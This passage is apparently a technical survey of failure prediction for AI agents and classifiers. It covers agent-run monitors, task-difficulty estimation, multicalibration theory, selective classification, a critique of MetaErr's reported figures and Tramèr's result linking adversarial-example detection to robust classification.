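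|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

On SWE-rebench, the within-task AUROC was still about 0.50 after 20 turns, while the pooled figure was 0.66 to 0.67.

Published monitors did no better early on. On SWE-rebench, the tree ensembles from *EarlyEval* reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but a within-task AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.52 after its first step. Automata, a monitor that models a run as a sequence of states, had a within-task AUROC of 0.51 after one turn of SWE-agent. Some of its apparent skill came from leaked information about the run's length, because the original version made its prediction a quarter of the way through a run, a point that can't be identified until the run is over. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used a fixed number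 of turns instead, its AUROC fell from 0.63 to 0.57.

A model's activations might contain signs of failure that do not appear in its text. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) reported that linear probes on activations could predict an agent's failure from the first round of interaction. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained similar probes on the Laguna and Qwen3.6 runs, but the probes' within-task AUROC averaged only 0.51. Three simple measures of a run's length beat the best Laguna probe on pooled AUROC by 0.03 to 0.09, but were no better than chance within tasks. The two studies used different tasks, so the second does not refute the first. The Laguna test was precise enough to rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, but not one of 0.53.

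Monitors might be bad at telling successful runs from failed runs of the same task only because their training rewards them for recognising hard tasks. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed that incentive by training a small language model on pairs of runs at the same task, one successful and one failed. After reading up to 20,000 tokens of a run, the model still had a within-task AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. By then, 88% of the agents had run tests and a third had edited code.

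This is not fully independent confirmation, because the main dataset was again SWE-rebench and the two studies share a co-author, Wesley Assunção, who also worked on the comparison of different models. But simpler predictors also scored between 0.48 and 0.51 in three other combinations of model and agent software.

### When the signs of failure appear

Monitors predict failure better as a run goes on. Part of the rise in the SWE-agent table could come from short runs dropping out, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues repeated the test on a fixed set of runs that all lasted at least ten turns. The within-task AUROC still rose, from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. On SWE-rebench, Srinivasan and colleagues found the first signs of failure later, with an AUROC of 0.52 at 30,000 tokens, 0.54 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 60,000. Only 23% of runs were still going at 60,000 tokens, so stopping runs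 at that point could save little.

Weaker agents' failures were easier to predict. After ten turns of SWE-agent, the within-task AUROC was 0.64 for the smallest Llama model and 0.57 for the largest. On LiveClawBench it was 0.83 for the weakest of the 17 models and below 0.50 for the two strongest. These 17 figures are imprecise because they come from an average of only about 60 pairs each, but AUROC clearly fell as the models' ability rose (correlation −0.66). Weak agents may fail in more visible ways, such as repeating a command that has already failed. If the trend continues, monitors that work on today's agents will be less useful for future ones.

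### Estimating difficulty before a run

If most of the predictable part of failure is task difficulty, an operator could try to estimate it before spending anything on a run. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, did this with item response theory, which exam designers use to compare questions and candidates:

P(success) = σ(θ − β)

As in the ADeLe formula, σ turns the gap between the agent's ability θ and the task's difficulty β into a probability. If θ is one unit higher than β, the agent has a 73% chance of success. Ge and colleagues estimated β for tasks that agents had already attempted, then trained a linear model to predict β from a language model's ratings and embeddings of each task.

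On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, the AUROC was 0.841. Those predictions used features that included the reference solution and the tests, which someone with an unsolved bug would not have. With ratings of the problem statement alone, the AUROC was 0.786. As with the ADeLe ratings, predictions were worse on new benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.74.

These scores partly reflect the agents' abilities. A baseline that gave each agent its average success rate, whatever the task, scored 0.718. *DARE* (2026) cites a similar result by Krsteski and Meyer, who reached 0.715 using the same difficulty estimate for every task. The problem statement therefore added about 0.07 to the baseline score, and the solution, tests and code added about 0.05 more. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) replaces the language model's ratings with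 measurements of the solution, the code and the prompt, which give the same values every time.

### Choosing tasks or stopping runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two uses of a prediction by replaying recorded runs, with the aim of solving as many different tasks as possible under a fixed token budget. Each time a policy chose a task, the program picked one of the agent's recorded runs on that task at random, subtracted the run's tokens from the budget, and removed the task if the run had solved it. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6 with 500 tasks and a budget of two million tokens.

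| How the policy chooses the next task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Takes each task in turn | 53.0 |
| Starts from Laguna's results and updates after every run | 162.0 |
| Ranks tasks by Laguna's success rate per token of cost | 166.6 |
| Knows Qwen3.6's own success rates | 172.9 |

The two models' success rates on individual tasks had a correlation of 0.86, so one model's record predicted the other's well. However, every policy except the first also had access to each task's average cost for Qwen3.6. Some of the gain therefore comes from choosing cheap tasks, which an operator could not do as precisely with new tasks.

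They tested early stopping on Laguna with 250 held-out tasks, using Automata after five turns. Stopping runs early without choosing tasks solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing tasks did, and no more than taking tasks in turn. Adding the monitor to the policy that chose tasks reduced the number solved by only 0.6 to 4.2 on average.

They then simulated better monitors to find out how accurate one must be before stopping runs helps. The monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and about 0.93 with five million. Early monitors score 0.50 to 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets of two to ten million tokens, though it did with 25 million. When the budget is small, a policy that chooses well probably uses most of it on tasks the agent usually solves, which leaves few failing runs to stop.

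A rough calculation shows why a weak monitor helps so little. Suppose a monitor's scores for successes and failures form bell curves of equal width, and the operator accepts stopping 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. The monitor would then stop only 7% of the failing runs if its AUROC were 0.55, compared with 57% if it were 0.90.

The replay also assumes the operator can skip hard tasks. Someone who needs a particular bug fixed cannot spend the budget on an easier one instead.

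### The case for monitors

A monitor that mainly detects how hard a task is can still save computation. Across three benchmarks, ending runs early and recording *EarlyEval*'s predictions as their results saved 13% to 26% of the agents' steps, and 89% to 97% of those predictions were right. The agents' scores changed by one or two percentage points on average. *EarlyEval*'s tests held out agents but not tasks, so the trees were trained on other agents' attempts at the same tasks. This fits its purpose, since a new agent normally takes the same benchmark as earlier ones. Ending a benchmark run early also loses no useful work.

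Stopping an agent that someone is relying on is riskier. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor from a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It reads the issue and the agent's last eight steps, and raises no alarm during the first 20 steps. Its training data included pairs of runs on the same issue, one successful and one failed. When they set the threshold to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, the monitor saved 14.6% to 20.4% of the tokens for four models.

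By these figures, the share of issues Qwen3.6-27B solves would fall from 66.6% to about 63.4%, while the tokens used per solved issue would fall by about 16%. A rule that only stops long runs would lower the tokens per solved issue by about 7%, so run length alone does not explain the monitor's savings.

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma et al., 2026) directly measured the cost per solved issue, counting the cost of its small monitor and the successes the monitor stopped by mistake. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the monitor cut this cost by 4.5% on SWE-bench Verified and kept 99% of the successes. On issues from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, it cut the cost by 24% but kept only 72% of the successes. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, it cut the cost on Pro by 31% and kept 92% of the successes, but it never stopped a run on Verified.

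The small monitor achieved these savings with AUROCs of only about 0.56 to 0.65, partly because it cost so little to run. On Verified with Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 5 ranked failures much better than the small monitor (an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.56), but using it as the monitor cost $127 instead of $0.44 and raised the cost per solved issue by 35%.

Neither study shows how much of the saving comes from giving up on hard issues. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that stopping hard tasks after 20,000 tokens is wasteful when an operator could have filtered them out beforehand. That argument is strongest when the operator can estimate difficulty well in advance. On SWE-rebench, predictions from the issue text and project name had a pooled AUROC of 0.62, while predictions made after watching the first turns had 0.66 to 0.67. The first turns may therefore reveal some difficulty that isn't apparent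 from the description.

### When acting on a good prediction does harm

An alarm can also lead the operator to interrupt a run that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the overall effect as:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervening helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d), where p is the agent's failure rate without intervention, r is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of successful runs that it ruins.

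The monitor had a pooled AUROC of 0.94 on only 21 held-out tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its instructions. On questions that require several steps of research, MiniMax-M2.1 normally succeeded 64% of the time. Even the least harmful version of the system lowered that rate by about 26 percentage points. For GLM-4.7, the best version made no difference.

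The monitor helped on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks where the agents nearly always failed. In a trial of 50 tasks with Qwen-3-8B, p was 89%, r was 12% and d was 56%. With those values of r and d, intervening helps when the failure rate is above 82%, and the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. On all 202 tasks, adding warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a trial like the 50-task one before using any monitor to intervene.

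The response to an alarm can matter as much as the prediction. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of restarting Qwen3.6-27B, with a threshold set to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. The new run either started from scratch or could inspect and reuse the stopped run's code edits. The table gives percentages of all runs, calculated from their published rates.

| | Fresh start | Edits available |
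|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped | 22.8 | 22.8 |
| Of these, solved after the restart | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Successful runs stopped | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Of these, failed after the restart | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Change in success rate | +0.2 | +5.2 |

The alarms were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the agent could keep when it restarted. Restarting with the edits kept used 44% more tokens than letting every run finish, and restarting from scratch used 18% more.

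Srinivasan and colleagues also found little value in restarting runs. They replayed runs, stopping some at 20,000 tokens and restarting them, with a limit on the total tokens for both attempts. In 216 of 224 comparisons, letting every run continue was better on success, cost or both, and worse on neither. Under a limit of 75,000 tokens, restarting runs chosen by the monitor solved up to two percentage points more of the tasks than restarting runs chosen at random. Nearly all of that gain came from which tasks the monitor restarted, rather than from picking out the worse attempts at each task.

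Whether a retry can work depends on why the run failed. Shi and Assunção distinguish failures caused by hard issues, weak models and bad runs, in which a model fails on an issue it can often solve. Bad runs seem common. In repeated attempts by two older Llama models, differences between runs accounted for 42% of the variation in results, and the difficulty of the issue accounted for 53%.

Current monitors are poorly suited to finding the failures that a retry would fix. Suppose an agent solves 90% of easy issues and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A monitor that flags hard issues would catch 90% of the failures, but a retry would fix only 10% of those. The monitor would miss the failures on easy issues, 90% of which a retry would fix.

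## When a second model can know more than the first

If a failure predictor can identify where a primary model will go wrong, an engineer could use its predictions to correct the primary model. Once the engineer had corrected every error the predictor could find, it would have no errors left to predict. The strength of this objection to failure predictors depends mainly on how well the primary model was trained and what information each model has.

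### Reversing the answer

When a question has only two possible answers, correcting the primary model can be easy. Suppose a bank's classifier predicts whether borrowers will repay their loans, and a failure predictor finds a group for which the classifier is wrong 60% of the time. Reversing the classifier's answers for that group cuts its error rate there to 40%, without any retraining.

Once the bank has reversed the classifier's answers wherever that improves accuracy, the classifier is right at least half the time in every group the predictor can identify. A predictor limited to yes-or-no forecasts is then most accurate if it never forecasts a failure.

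The predictor can still rank cases by risk, because failure rates below 50% can differ widely. In this example, the classifier predicts that all 1,000 borrowers will repay:

| Group | Borrowers | Wrong predictions | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Self-employed | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Total | 1,000 | 210 | 21% |

Reversing the classifier's answers for self-employed borrowers would increase the errors in that group from 200 to 300. But a predictor that ranks these borrowers as more likely to be misclassified has an AUROC of 0.79. If the bank sends them all to a loan officer, the classifier's accuracy is 98% on the remaining borrowers, compared with 79% on all borrowers.

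With many classes, even yes-or-no forecasts of failure can be useful, because knowing that an answer is wrong does not reveal the right one. Suppose a classifier with ten classes answers "cat" for a group of blurred photographs. Cats appear in 28% of them, and each of the other nine classes accounts for 8%. A forecast that the classifier is wrong will be correct 72% of the time, but no other answer would be right as often as "cat". The best answer can be wrong almost 50% of the time with two classes, almost 90% with ten and almost 99% with 100.

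Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, call a classifier swap-optimal if no rule for replacing one answer with another would reduce its loss, the penalty for its errors. For example, changing every "cat" to "dog" should not reduce an image classifier's loss. They consider this a weak requirement that is reasonable to expect of a well-trained classifier. But a classifier that meets it may still give wrong probabilities, which a failure predictor can exploit.

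### The theorem on multicalibration

Suppose the bank's classifier gives every borrower a 79% chance of repaying. This implies a 21% chance of failure for each prediction, which is correct on average. A failure predictor that reads the borrower's type of employment would instead forecast 2% for salaried borrowers and 40% for self-employed ones. Gollakota and colleagues measure how much better such forecasts are with the predictor's advantage:

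advantage = E[(ℓ − s)²] − E[(ℓ − f)²]

E is the average over all cases, ℓ is the actual loss, s is the loss implied by the primary model's own probabilities, and f is the failure predictor's forecast. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the advantage is the difference between two Brier scores. In the example, the advantage is 0.166 − 0.130 = 0.036.

The predictor has this advantage because the classifier's probabilities are right overall but wrong within each group. A multicalibrated model avoids this problem because its probabilities are right within every subgroup that a given class of tests can pick out. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration as a protection against discrimination. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a medical model that is calibrated for the population but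 not for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall calibration error much.

Multicalibration error measures the worst mismatch the tests can find:

multicalibration error = max |E[(y − p) · c]|

Here y is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 otherwise, and p is the classifier's probability of repayment. Each test c gives every borrower a weight between −1 and 1, and the formula uses the largest result from any test. If a test gives self-employed borrowers a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, the result is 0.095, which is the self-employed share of all borrowers (0.5) times the error in their probability (0.19).

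The theorem uses a particular set of tests. For each possible failure predictor, a test compares the predictor's forecast with the loss implied by the primary model's probabilities. When the loss is 0 or 1, the size of a case's weight is the difference between the two forecasts. Gollakota and colleagues proved that, for these tests:

½ × best advantage ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(best advantage)

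The right-hand side takes the best advantage over a slightly larger class, which includes blends of the failure predictors with the primary model's own estimate. In the bank example, the two forecasts differ by 0.19 for every borrower, and the multicalibration error is 0.036, which is between the limits of 0.018 and 0.19.

A failure predictor can therefore have an advantage only if the primary model fails at least one of these multicalibration tests. If the model fails one, an engineer can use that test to build a predictor with an advantage. The advantage may be small, since a multicalibration error of 0.036 guarantees an advantage of only about 0.001.

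The bank can repair its classifier by replacing the 79% with 98% for salaried borrowers and 60% for self-employed ones. The classifier will still predict that everyone repays and still be wrong 210 times. But its probabilities will now rank the borrowers just as the failure predictor did, so the predictor's advantage disappears. The retraining objection is therefore stronger for probabilities than for answers. If a predictor has an advantage, the primary model's probabilities could be improved, even when the predictor cannot improve any answer. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) expresses this idea as a requirement that no model in a chosen class be correlated with the primary model's remaining errors, even among cases with the same prediction.

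### Experiments on bank data

Gollakota and colleagues tested the theorem on two public datasets, about credit card defaults and a bank's marketing campaign. They trained six types of primary model and four types of failure predictor: a decision tree, boosted trees, a support vector machine and a small neural network. Each predictor used the primary model's inputs and predicted probability to forecast that model's squared error. They measured multicalibration error as the largest calibration error among 13 subgroups in one dataset and 15 in the other, defined by combinations of features such as occupation, education and gender.

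Every type of predictor that Gollakota and colleagues tested had a larger advantage when the primary model's multicalibration error was higher. They then compared subgroups using the neural network predictor. For primary models with poorly calibrated probabilities (naive Bayes classifiers, support vector machines and single decision trees), the predictor's advantage was larger in the subgroups with the worst calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, the advantage was negligible in every subgroup.

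When a model gives a probability of 0.5, its squared error is 0.25 whatever happens, so no second model can forecast that error better than the first model's own probability does. A model that gives every borrower a 50% chance of repaying would pass this check even if they all repaid. Gollakota and colleagues suggest repeating the check with several measures of loss that miss different mistakes. Marking each answer right or wrong also avoids the problem at 0.5, because the mark still depends on whether the borrower repays.

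### What a small predictor can add

If the primary model is a large, well-trained neural network, a predictor that uses only a few features of the same inputs may add little. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for networks whose squared error is close to the lowest possible for their size.

One argument starts with a small network that can detect a pattern in a large network's errors. An engineer could attach the small network to the large one and use it to correct the output, which would give a slightly larger network with a lower error. But error can't fall below zero, so large gains of this kind are possible at only a limited number of network sizes.

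For tests by networks with k units, there are at most (k + 2)/α exceptional sizes, where α is a number the user chooses. At every other size, the multicalibration error is at most √(α + ε), where ε is how far the network's squared error is above the lowest possible. For example, if k = 98 and α = 0.01, there are at most 10,000 exceptional sizes, and a network of any other size with ε near 0 has a multicalibration error of at most about 0.1.

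This result describes the best networks that exist at each size, which training may not find. Błasiok and colleagues warn that their proof does not cover the usual training methods or establish how much data is needed. It also assumes that the data always come from the same source. If a camera's images become blurred after training, the primary model may be far from optimal on them, and a small predictor trained on the new failures could identify many others.

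The Risk Advisor's results are consistent with this. Lahoti and colleagues found that it predicted failures only slightly better than the primary model's own confidence did on images. The gains were larger on most of the tables of personal and medical data, where many of the primary models were simpler or were applied to unfamiliar groups.

A failure predictor can also have information that the primary model lacks. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model trained on X-rays but also has each patient's medical history. Suppose the model gives 1,000 patients a 20% chance of having a disease, the best possible estimate from their X-rays, and so predicts "no disease" for all of them.

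| Medical history | Patients | With the disease | Failure rate of "no disease" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier illness | 250 | 125 | 50% |
| No earlier illness | 750 | 75 | 10% |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

A predictor that uses only the patient's history can now find a group of patients for whom the primary model fails five times as often as for the other group. No amount of training on X-rays would give the primary model this information. The hospital could also use the history to correct the primary model's probabilities, even if it cannot retrain the model.

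The primary model computes its internal activations from its own inputs, so a powerful predictor given those inputs could in principle compute them too. A small predictor could not, so giving it the activations may help. Gollakota and colleagues apply their theorem to networks that use the same activations to produce two outputs, the answer and the expected loss. If the loss output has a clear advantage when training ends, the answer output has not made full use of those activations. The loss output may still have helped during training by showing where the answers were poor.

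The theorem compares a predictor with the primary model's own probabilities, so it does not apply when the primary model gives none. Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in images, has a second output that estimates how well its outline overlaps the true one. The outline alone does not provide this estimate. An AI agent also may not give a probability that its run will succeed.

### The gap between real and ideal selective classifiers

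*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real selective classifiers, which withhold low-confidence answers, with an ideal one that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

Withholding answers cannot increase the number of correct ones, so even the ideal classifier can raise the primary model's accuracy only to a limit. If the primary model is right on a share *a* of inputs when it answers all of them, its accuracy when it answers only a share *d* is at most *a*/*d*, or 100% if *d* is smaller than *a*.

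The bank's classifier has an accuracy of 79%. Suppose the bank uses the classifier's answers for 900 borrowers: all the salaried ones and 400 self-employed ones chosen at random. On average, 490 + 240 = 730 of those answers will be right, an accuracy of 81.1%. The ceiling is 79/0.9, or 87.8%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

Rabanser and Papernot attribute this gap to five sources:

| Source of the gap | Suggested response |
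|---|---|
| The correct answer depends partly on chance | Measure it by collecting several labels per input |
| The primary model is too simple | Use a larger model |
| The confidence scores rank inputs in the wrong order | Average several models, or train a second model to score the answers |
| The sample used for setting the threshold and testing is small | Collect more data |
| Training was incomplete, or conditions have changed | Train better, or adapt the model to the new data |

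If the failures among self-employed borrowers are purely random, the whole gap in the bank example comes from the first source, and no failure predictor could reduce it.

A common way to improve confidence scores is to rescale them, for example by turning every 90% into 80% and every 70% into 60%. This can make the probabilities more accurate, but it leaves their order unchanged, so the classifier withholds the same answers as before. The bank's repair instead gives different probabilities to borrowers who previously had the same one.

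Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant, can change how inputs are ordered by confidence when there are more than two classes, but it rarely does. Rabanser and Papernot give a three-class example in which one input's confidence falls from 57.6% to 41.1% and another's falls from 51.2% to 42.8%, which reverses their order. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved the calibration of three networks but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most.

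The gap grew as Rabanser and Papernot applied more severe corruptions to CIFAR-10 photographs. They also ran a smaller test on exam questions with Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model. The area between the real and ideal curves was 0.018 for the easiest quarter of the questions, 0.107 for the full set and 0.316 for the quarter with the least certain answers.

Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small neural network to predict a classifier's failures from 512 of its internal features, using data held out from the classifier's training. On CIFAR-10, the predictor's advantage over the classifier's own confidence hardly changed as the classifier trained. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, the advantage grew considerably for ordinary classifiers but not for averages of five networks. They conclude that a classifier is effectively ideal whenever a failure predictor cannot improve on the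 classifier's own confidence.

The evidence does not support that strong a conclusion. The charts show how the advantage changed after the first round of training, so a flat line could also mean that the advantage was large throughout. A small network may also find no advantage because it is too weak to detect the errors. Even if no predictor of any kind had an advantage, the classifier could be far from ideal. For example, a model that gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads has perfect probabilities, and nobody can predict its failures. Its accuracy stays at 50% however many answers it withholds, although the ceiling is 100% when it answers half of the tosses.

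### MetaErr and the ceiling

Totakura and Chakraborty (2026) report in *MetaErr* almost perfect failure prediction from images alone. They deliberately trained their primary model, the image classifier GoogLeNet, to have low accuracy. They then ran it on held-out images and trained ResNet-50, a larger network, to predict from each image whether GoogLeNet's answer would be right. They did this for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

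Like Zhang and colleagues, they report the primary model's accuracy at different shares of inputs answered. They also tested a combined method that averages MetaErr's probability of success with GoogLeNet's own confidence. They tested several existing measures of uncertainty too, including Energy, which uses the network's raw outputs, and DDU, which also checks how unusual an image's internal features are. The table compares some of the published accuracies with the ceiling a/d, all in percent. Bold figures exceed the ceiling by more than rounding could explain.

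| Images | Accuracy on all | Share answered | Ceiling | MetaErr | Combined | Energy | DDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.08 | 70 | 91.54 | 91.51 | **92.54** | 65.26 | 65.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.08 | 90 | 71.20 | 71.17 | **72.19** | 64.55 | 64.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.16 | 40 | 57.90 | 57.89 | **58.62** | **58.58** | **59.89** |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.16 | 80 | 28.95 | 28.94 | **29.77** | 27.97 | **30.67** |
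| SVHN | 19.55 | 30 | 65.17 | 65.19 | **66.53** | **68.99** | **68.63** |

The bold figures are impossible if every column describes the same primary model on the same test images. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and GoogLeNet classified 6,408 of them correctly. An accuracy of 92.54% on 7,000 images would require 6,478 correct answers, 70 more than GoogLeNet produced.

The published figures are averages over three runs, but averaging does not explain the excess, because the ceiling applies to each run and therefore to the average. Learning the test answers would not have let the predictor beat the ceiling either, since even a ranking made from the correct answers can only reach it. The calculations may contain a mistake, or the figures may come from different models or test images.

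The accuracies listed for ranking CIFAR-10 images by GoogLeNet's own confidence fail another check. They are 90.87% on the first 7,000 images and 78.76% on the first 8,000, or about 6,361 and 6,301 correct answers. The number correct cannot fall, because the 8,000 images include the first 7,000.

MetaErr's own figures, without GoogLeNet's confidence, are within 0.07 percentage points of the ceiling at every share answered on all three datasets, so they do not clearly exceed it. On CIFAR-10, this would mean the predictor separated 6,408 successes from 3,592 failures with only a few mistakes. By comparison, the Risk Advisor had an AUROC of 0.80 on CIFAR-10 with a different primary model.

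Such precision would be surprising for a predictor that sees only the image. To predict whether GoogLeNet will label a photograph correctly, it has to predict GoogLeNet's answer and recognise enough of the photograph to determine whether that answer is right. If ResNet-50 could do this almost without error, it would probably also be a far better classifier than GoogLeNet, and the obvious step would be to train it on the original task.

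In a second experiment, Totakura and Chakraborty used MetaErr to help train a classifier on few labelled images. The classifier labelled new images, and MetaErr chose which of those labels to use in the next round of training. With 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the classifier's final accuracy was 47.4%, compared with 45.6% for the best existing method. With 500, both methods reached about 17%. MetaErr had much less training data here than in the main experiment, so these results do not contradict the near-perfect figures. But if it had reliably picked out correct labels, the gains would probably have been larger.

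The weak primary model would limit the value of the main results even if they were correct. Totakura and Chakraborty chose it to create a challenging test, but poor training also leaves more mistakes for a second model to find. On SVHN, GoogLeNet's accuracy of 19.55% is about what a classifier would score by answering "1" every time, because roughly a fifth of the test digits are 1s. If GoogLeNet did mostly answer "1", a second model could predict most of its failures by checking whether the digit was a 1.

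The published figures are therefore not reliable evidence that failures can be predicted almost perfectly from images, or that MetaErr is better than the other methods. They also do not show that the approach fails. Totakura and Chakraborty could settle this by publishing each image's score alongside GoogLeNet's answer, so that others could recalculate the curves.

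## Perturbations chosen to make a model fail

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a particular model fail. The attacker searches for a change that will do this, whereas blur, typos and missing values usually happen by accident. A person may see no difference from the original, yet the primary model gets the altered input wrong, often with high confidence.

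Adversarial examples are the hardest held-out test for a failure predictor, because an attacker who knows about the predictor can look for a change that fools both models at once. Many studies test only the easier case, in which the attack targets the main model alone. Ma and colleagues, for example, made their adversarial images to fool CLIP, not FailSAE, which predicts CLIP's failures. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests one failure score separately under ordinary corruptions, attacks designed without regard to the score, and attacks designed to take it into account.

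### Detectors that can reject an input

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved a limit on what such tests can be expected to show. The proof concerns detectors, which either assign an input to a class or reject it as perturbed. A primary model and a failure predictor with a cut-off together form such a detector.

The size of the change is limited to a maximum, ε. For images, researchers usually measure size either by the largest change to any pixel value or by the overall distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). A limit of 8/255 per pixel means each colour value can move by at most 8 of its 255 steps.

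A detector is robust on an image, up to size ε, if it meets two conditions:

- It gives the right class for the unaltered image.
- For every altered version within distance ε, it either gives the right class or rejects.

The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. An ordinary classifier cannot reject, so it is robust only if it gives the right class for every version of the image within the distance. Robust accuracy is the share of images on which a system is robust.

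### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's theorem says that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size ε can build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, with at least the same robust accuracy. Given an image that may have been altered, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector. If it gives a class, output that class.
2. If it rejects, search the images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and output the class it gives.
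3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, call the original image x and the altered one x̂, which is at most ε/2 away. Suppose the search finds an accepted image x′, at most ε/2 from x̂. By the triangle inequality, going from x to x′ directly is never longer than going through x̂:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is within ε of the original. If the detector is robust on x, every image it accepts within that distance gets the right class, including x′. The search must also succeed, because the detector accepts the original image, which is within ε/2 of x̂. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

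The theorem also has a converse. Given a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, one can build a detector robust to changes of size ε by rejecting any image that has a differently classified image within ε/2. Suppose this detector accepted an image x̂, altered from x by at most ε, and gave it the wrong class. Every image within ε/2 of x̂ would then have that wrong class, including the one halfway between x and x̂. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so this cannot happen. The detector also rejects unaltered images close to a boundary between classes.

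Together, the two results mean that detection is easier than classification only in that it can tolerate changes twice as large. Systems with mathematically guaranteed robustness fit this closely. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr found a classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and a detector with 37% at 8/255. When the sizes were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

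### A slow search that needs no extra data

The new classifier is impractical because it would have to search too many images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can move up to four steps in either direction, there are up to 9³⁰⁷² images to search. A faster search that follows the detector's scores might find an accepted image, but it isn't guaranteed to.

The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, however, because it uses the trained detector unchanged and does all its extra computation when classifying an input. According to Tramèr, a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation does. Earlier work proved that on one artificial task, robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification, regardless of computing power. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on adversarial examples can classify every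 training image correctly under attack and still fail on new ones. If extra computation does not help, a very robust classifier would be surprising even if it were too slow to run.

Tramèr presents this as a judgement based on current evidence, and later work complicates it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that matching human performance under attack would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. Computation therefore matters too, at least during training. But the new classifier uses its extra computation only after training, when there is less reason to expect it to help.

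### Fourteen published detectors

The theorem provides a check on published results. If a detector's claimed accuracy at ε is higher than the best known classifier's accuracy at ε/2, either the detector's makers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification or the claim is wrong.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors. Many of the papers gave error rates instead of robust accuracy, so Tramèr calculated a lower limit:

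robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (errors on unaltered images + false alarms + missed attacks)

One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 5%, 20% and 19%, which give at least 56%. Tramèr left out papers that report only an AUROC, because the same calculation is impossible for them. The table shows nine of the 16 results for the 14 detectors.

| Images | Largest change, ε | Detector's claim at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
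|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 per pixel | 98% | 94% |
| MNIST | 8.9 overall | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 overall | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26/255 per pixel | 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | 2/255 per pixel | 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 per pixel | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 26/255 per pixel | 7% | 5% |

The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any then known. Tramèr describes the implied robustness as far beyond the state of the art, which is true for most of the 12, but the gap was only two points for one ImageNet detector and four for one MNIST detector.

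The second row of the table is impossible because a change of 8.9 is larger than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often turn a 3 into a real 8. Even attacks of ordinary size sometimes change the correct answer. The 2024 study of robustness limits found that people score only about 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fit their original label.

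Most of the 14 papers tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, designed without regard to the detector. The published figures may be correct for those attacks, but they do not support a claim about every change up to size ε. Other researchers later broke several of the detectors with stronger attacks, as one would have expected from the check.

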